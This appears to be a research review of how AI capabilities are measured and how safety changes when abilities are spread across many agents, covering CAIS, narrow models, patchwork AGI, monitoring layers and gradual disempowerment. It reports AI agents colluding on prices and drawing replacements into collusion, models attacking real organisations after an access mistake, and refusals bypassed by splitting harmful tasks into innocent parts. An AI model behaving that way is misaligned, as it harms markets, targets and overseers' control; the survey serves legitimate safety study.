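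An improvement in a model's weakest tested skills can predict a sharp improvement in an untested skill only if the tested and untested skills tend to improve together. But it could be a useful warning even if skills were unrelated, because a complex attack requires several of them at once.

A model's lowest score across all abilities is a poor warning signal. On Hendrycks and colleagues' list, the lowest score was zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the total score more than doubled.

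Calculating a separate floor for each kind of attack would be more useful. Suppose an attack on a power grid needs planning, coding and knowledge of control systems, and a model scores 8, 9 and 3 out of 10 on these. Its floor for this attack is 3, the lowest of the three scores, and abilities the attack doesn't need, such as drawing, don't affect it. If a later version scores 7 on control systems, the floor rises to 7, and the developer knows that the old weakness no longer offers much protection. This takes more work than calculating one floor, because somebody has to list the abilities each attack needs and check that the model can't get around its weakest one.

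Morris and colleagues also suggest that governments could use such profiles to see which spikes are growing fastest. If models were quickly getting better at finding software flaws, for instance, a government could strengthen cybersecurity at banks and power grids before attackers caught up.

### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic uses a general measure of capabilities to detect whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in "aggregate capabilities" doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

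Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years' gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic measured the pace of capability progress. The company built its own version of Epoch AI's index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, then compared the slope of the scores before and after a chosen model.

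| Where the trend is split | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Progress had sped up, but whether its pace had doubled depended on where Anthropic split the trend. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers.

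This use of an index doesn't assume a single underlying ability, because Anthropic isn't using tested skills to infer untested ones. An average of unrelated skills can still rise faster than before. But the average can hide the acceleration that matters most. Suppose an index covers ten skills that each normally gain 10 points a year. If the gain in AI research triples to 30 and the other gains stay the same, the average gain rises only to 12. Anthropic's other condition, whether models could replace its researchers, would be more likely to detect that acceleration.

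The objection that capability has no natural units also applies here, since a doubling on one scale could be a smaller or larger change on another. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar problem. It would be met if a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has no way to measure a generation. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months. That would be easier to check, and it wouldn't require a scale of general intelligence, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and research.

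Anthropic's policy lists energy, robotics and weapons development as other fields where automated research could be dangerous, but for now it tests models' research ability only in AI. This is partly because AI research probably suits current models and is easier to assess, and partly because automating it could quickly bring on all the other dangers. The second reason is about cause and effect, so it can still apply if being good at one kind of research doesn't make a model good at others. But a model could become good at designing weapons without being good at AI research, and these tests wouldn't reveal it.

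### General categories in law

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, uses legal compute thresholds, but the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't.

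"General" in the Act only means broad, so the law would still make sense if general intelligence were an incoherent category. But the law could fail to cover narrow models. A model that only designed viruses would probably not count as general-purpose, however much compute its developer used.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, depends more on a general category. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, but it hasn't become law. Any definition of superintelligence that compares a system's overall ability with people's has to specify which tasks count and how much each matters. A list of traits avoids some of this difficulty because an inspector can check them one at a time.

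The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Broad definitions can easily do this. A ban on any system that could help improve AI, for example, would cover Claude Opus 5.5, which already designs some experiments more efficiently than experts do. People who think current models are too dangerous might welcome that. But a legislator who wanted to ban only future systems would need a threshold for each trait, and would face the same measurement problems as the companies.

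The main argument for a broad category is that a list of known dangers leaves out the unknown ones. The companies' lists support this. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI doesn't. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its models have broken into real organisations. OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure, so a danger may stay off its main list if nobody has built a good test for it. It keeps a second list of capabilities that need more research, including the ability to survive and replicate without human help. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach beyond its framework, which it is now rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

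Companies can also take broad precautions without a precise category. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can decide case by case which of its own models count as "advanced", but a law that could lead to fines or prison needs a clearer boundary.

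Lawmakers could use a model's breadth or compute to decide which developers must look for dangers, including unlisted ones, and named capabilities to decide which safeguards those developers need. To cover narrow models that design viruses, they could add a separate trigger for any model trained mainly on pathogen data, whatever its size.

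## Does safety change when abilities are spread over many systems?

A narrow model that designs viruses is dangerous, but a narrow scope can also make AI safer. A translation program that can't run code or send emails can do little harm beyond mistranslating something. Some researchers therefore propose building useful AI out of limited parts. Others study what happens when many limited systems work together, because a group may be able to do things that none of its members can.

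### Comprehensive AI Services

The best-known proposal for limited systems is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler treats AI as a resource rather than an entity, as he does in his essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. He imagines a growing collection of services that each do one kind of task, such as translating or designing engines, instead of one agent that can do everything. Together, the services would eventually cover every task people want done, including developing new services.

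Drexler would give each service a bounded task without limiting its knowledge. A translation service's task, for example, ends when it returns the translated text. He thinks it could have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still have no reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off, because nothing that happens after the translation counts towards its objective. Better training would make it more focused, since developers who want fast, cheap translations penalise any computation that doesn't improve them.

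As in the essay, he separates development from use. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day to train the next version, without any single car having to learn. Each released version stays fixed, so developers can test the same version people will use.

When abilities are spread over many services, no single agent has broad goals. Several services can propose designs for a bridge while others look for flaws in them. Such a group needn't behave like one agent, even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three services vote on designs A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has no consistent goal.

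Drexler admits there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can develop any software could develop a dangerous agent, and interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also expects particular trouble from people who deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Models that can do only one thing

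A CAIS translator may know a great deal about chemistry. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting knowledge as well, by building models with "bounded competence" that are reliable in one domain and obviously useless outside it.

Their example, Mini-Enedina, calculates how rotating shafts in machinery bend and when they will fail. It has 37.5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than many language models. The team created 60,000 training examples by solving the relevant equations numerically and checking the results. On 6,000 new problems, all the model's answers had the right structure and passed an automatic check of the numbers. When the team asked about history or literature, the model produced repetitive nonsense.

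The team acknowledges that nonsense is not a refusal. A person would notice it, but another program using the output might not. Questions near the edge of the domain could be worse, because a wrong answer about a flat plate might look much like a right answer about a shaft. The team also didn't compare Mini-Enedina with a general model trained on the same examples, so its accuracy may come more from clean data than from narrowness.

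Narrow systems still have a safety benefit, since a program that can only do shaft calculations can't be persuaded to write malware. This benefit is easier to get if skills are separate. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, where one ability governs all the others, a developer might be unable to build a system that excels at engineering without also making it excel at hacking. Limiting a system's scope is therefore one of the few safety proposals that look better if general intelligence is not a coherent category.

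### Safety by proof

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) summarises the approach as having three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

Take a simplified insulin pump. The specification is that no dose may take the patient's blood sugar below 4. According to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 2, and everything else lowers it by at most 1 before the next reading. The pump may therefore give *d* units only if

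reading − 2*d* − 1 ≥ 4.

With a reading of 9, the AI can give at most two units. The proof holds however the AI chooses its doses, even if nobody understands how the AI works. But suppose the patient goes running, which lowers their blood sugar by 3. After two units, their blood sugar falls to 9 − 4 − 3 = 2. The proof is still valid, but the world model it relies on was wrong because it didn't account for the run.

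Engineers can write a good world model and specification for a pump, but for an agent that might do anything on the internet, they would have to describe the internet and every kind of harm. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. Suppose an agent first runs program P, and runs a dangerous program only if P finishes. To predict whether the agent is safe, we would have to know whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it can take impractically long.

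The result doesn't depend on general intelligence, because the agent in the proof isn't intelligent at all. Some agents can still be verified, and developers can choose a system simple enough for a proof, such as the pump. This is another reason to keep the pump's scope narrow.

### Will people choose narrow systems?

The main objection is that people want broad agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent.

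Ngo doubts that many tasks can be split neatly between services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep the whole picture in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also argues that people use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to merge services that need the same faculties. If AI skills have little in common, his argument for merging is weaker, but his doubt about splitting tasks is unaffected.

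Drexler conceded some of this four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise and write code. He now thought people would probably build general agents. But he pointed out that companies still adapt general models to particular jobs, through extra training or instructions, because the adapted models are cheaper and more reliable. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect competition to favour specialised systems.

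However, a general model given a narrow job keeps its other skills. A translator built on such a model may be able to hack, and only its instructions and lack of access stop it. Access controls can fail. A configuration mistake, for example, let Anthropic's models attack real organisations. Mini-Enedina would have done nothing with the same internet connection.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that we should expect specialists because the best general models cost too much for most tasks. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and a specialist 10 cents, but the specialist costs $9,000 to build and test. The specialist pays for itself after 10,000 tasks. If the general model's price falls to 20 cents, it takes 90,000. Companies would therefore use specialists for common tasks and general models for rare ones, and would use general models for more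 tasks as their price fell. The market alone won't keep AI narrow, so somebody has to require narrow systems where failures would be serious.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one with the right skill or tools. If no agent can do the whole task, several agents divide it up.

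Their example is a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. It asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results. With some invented scores out of ten, we can see what delegation adds:

| | Searching | Reading filings | Analysing data |
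|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent C | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent D | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Group, each task to the best agent | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Group, each task to a random agent | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Each agent has a capability floor of 3, and the group has a floor of 9. Much of the group's ability comes from knowing which agent to ask, which is why Tomašev and colleagues think a better coordinator could suddenly transform the group without any improvement in the other agents. Such a change might not need a coordinator, because shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to find tools and work with one another.

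The example is dated, because a current model with a search tool and the ability to run code could probably write the report by itself. When the paper came out, most models could manage only software tasks that took people less than three hours. But groups matter even if their members are already general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AGI agents that form fully automated corporations, which might become superintelligent as a group.

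### Knowing when it has happened

A company can test a new model before releasing it, but nobody releases a patchwork AGI, so there is no equivalent point at which to test it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough domains to meet a "general-intelligence threshold". Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and which clusters of agents keep exchanging large amounts of information.

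Testing every possible group of agents is infeasible because even twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and more than a million groups in all. Monitors would have to concentrate on the groups that actually form.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a group might suddenly organise itself. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go first or give way. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Without any way to coordinate, each agent goes half the time and earns 2.5 on average. If they can tell from each other's history who should go, they average 4.

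In the model, such roles sustain themselves once the product of four factors exceeds 1: how long agents' identities persist, how well agents process signals, how clear the signals are, and how strong the shared conventions are. If the product is 0.9, making the signals 20% clearer raises it to 1.08, and the agents begin to settle into roles. No agent has become more capable, so tests of individual agents wouldn't reveal the change. Puelma Touzel also shows that patterns in the agents' behaviour could give a warning beforehand. This is a theory, and nobody has yet shown that groups of deployed AI agents cross such a threshold.

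### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with one another in a controlled market, with four layers of protection.

The first is the design of the market. Monitored gateways separate it from the open internet and from real financial systems. Every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner and must put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. Circuit breakers slow or stop trading if activity rises suspiciously fast. Fees discourage agents from harming others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95% redundant.

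The second layer is the safety of each agent. Before entering the market, an agent must meet standards for alignment, resistance to manipulation and reliable shutdown. Most existing alignment research belongs to this layer.

In the third layer, monitoring, people and software watch for collusion, concentrations of computing power and sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do. Some of the thresholds are kept secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

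The fourth layer is regulation, including insurance, international agreements and liability rules. Company law offers a precedent, since it can hold a firm responsible for something that no single employee did.

These layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only 1 event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the same flaw defeats every layer in 5% of cases, about 1 event in 20 gets past all four, even though each layer may still miss only 10% overall. A shared flaw is quite likely if the traders, the monitors and the AI judges that settle disputes all run on the same model.

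Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. A sealed market is safe but not very useful, and human reviewers could be overwhelmed. Safe agents may cost more to run and lose business to unsafe ones. Anyone who captured the market's central infrastructure, including a patchwork AGI, could switch off the protections. Many of the measures are still only proposals. Agents already work on the open internet, so governments would have to bring them into such markets or find ways to apply the same rules outside them.

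### Groups that fail when every member passes

The second layer can't replace the others, because a group of safe agents may not be safe. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) give a privacy example in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. One agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third handles insurance claims. Someone learns from the first agent that a customer's name is John, from the second that he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and from the third that he has no diagnosed heart condition.

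Each answer seems harmless, but together they suggest that John is worried about an undiagnosed heart problem. A privacy test that examined one agent at a time could pass all three.

Patil and colleagues tried several defences in 119 scenarios. Agents built on two 2025 models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked only 31% to 39% of sensitive questions when they just reasoned step by step. When they also considered what the questioner might be trying to work out, they blocked 89% to 97%, but legitimate requests succeeded less often, only 53% to 62% of the time. The best compromise let agents share their records of past questions and gave each agent a veto. They then blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions, and 66% to 70% of legitimate requests succeeded.

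The attacker in these tests received a correct plan in advance, so real attackers would probably do worse. Still, the shared records show that no agent could reliably recognise the leak without knowing what the others had revealed.

Franco and Gershenson argue that this is a general problem because safety is not "compositional", meaning that proving each agent is safe doesn't prove that the group is. They also describe misuse experiments, including one in which a combination of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models. In another, models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but only 6% to 17% when someone split it into innocent-looking parts and used a separate session for each.

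### Collusion and coordination failures

A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion (summarised in Ruan, 2026, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*). Researchers have studied collusion in some detail, particularly between agents that set prices.

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to, if they are patient and expect each other to retaliate against price cuts. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a month at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 for one month, after which both charge the low price and each earn 6 a month. If a shop values next month's profit at δ times this month's, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is worth more if δ is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

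In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but didn't know how demand worked. In one-off tests, the agents set prices within 5% of what economic theory predicts. The researchers then had the agents compete repeatedly.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
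|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to avoid price wars. All the agents would have passed a one-off test, because the high prices appeared only when patient agents met repeatedly.

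Collusion like this doesn't require general intelligence. Keppo and colleagues cite earlier work in which very simple learning programs, with no language or knowledge of economics, also learned to keep prices high. Differences in ability don't reliably prevent collusion. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents that had learned to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. When the researchers replaced one of the agents, the remaining agent was still willing to collude, and while the reward was available, it drew replacements into colluding, including ones based on other models. Erasing all of the agents' memory ended the collusion, but erasing only part of it often didn't.

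Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion between AI systems is fragile, and he later recommended using diverse systems that don't remember earlier interactions. The experiments largely support him, though differences in goals or information helped much more than differences in model size. Memory is harder to give up, because agents need it for long projects.

Agents can also fail when their interests don't conflict. Wen and colleagues' research agents, for instance, converged on the same few ideas. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that a well-aligned agent can take part in an "information cascade", in which agents copy one another's mistakes.

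Suppose a hundred agents take turns to judge whether an invoice is genuine. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier verdicts. If the first two agree, the third does best to follow them even against its own evidence, and so does every later agent. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree has a 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%, chance of being wrong, in which case every later agent copies the mistake. If the agents had voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would almost never have been wrong. Retraining the agents wouldn't help much, since each already reasons sensibly, but changing the order in which they share information would.

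### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control to many systems without any single failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

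These changes can reinforce one another. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits lobbying for rules that favour automation. The workers it has replaced have less money to oppose those rules and can't threaten to strike. Narrow systems that each took over one job would be enough to cause this if together they covered most jobs, even if none of them sought power.

Drexler argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Ngo disagrees, because a company gains nothing by keeping a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. Without the executive, the company's AI services may merge into one system that pursues shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler accepted that this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than others.

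The hardest step to establish is that people wouldn't use their remaining influence to protect themselves. Governments that live on oil revenue are an imperfect precedent. They depend less on taxes, and many treat their citizens badly, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. This suggests that laws about ownership, taxation and voting could prevent disempowerment if they were in place early enough. Uneven AI abilities might also slow disempowerment, because people would keep their bargaining power in jobs that AI does badly. But this would do little for most workers if only one in twenty had such a job.

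### Does generality move to the group?

Patchwork AGI does not assume that a single ability underlies all of a system's skills. The group in the financial example is good at three things because each of three agents is good at one of them, and their skills needn't have anything in common. But patchwork AGI is still general in the sense of having a broad range of skills, which now belongs to the group rather than to a single system. The same is true of CAIS, and Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

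*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be intelligent, because human intelligence also consists mostly of expertise in particular domains. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a common mechanism would disagree, but the archipelago would have the same abilities either way.

Generality is no easier to measure in a group than in a single system. Setting the threshold still requires a list of tasks, as any definition of AGI does, and someone also has to decide who belongs to the group. Tomašev and colleagues allow the group to include people, provided the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs. They recognise that a looser rule would make the idea trivial, since people working with AI can already do most things.

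Few of the proposed defences depend on the threshold. Circuit breakers, deposits and liability rules apply to a pair of price-fixing agents as well as to a patchwork AGI. Monitors could also replace the threshold with named dangers, as companies do when they test single models. For an attack on a power grid, they could look at all the agents that can communicate with each other and take the best score for each skill the attack needs. Suppose one agent scores 8 for planning, another 9 for coding and a third 7 for knowledge of control systems, and each scores 3 or less on the other two skills. Every agent would have a serious weakness when tested alone, but the group would score at least 7 on every skill.
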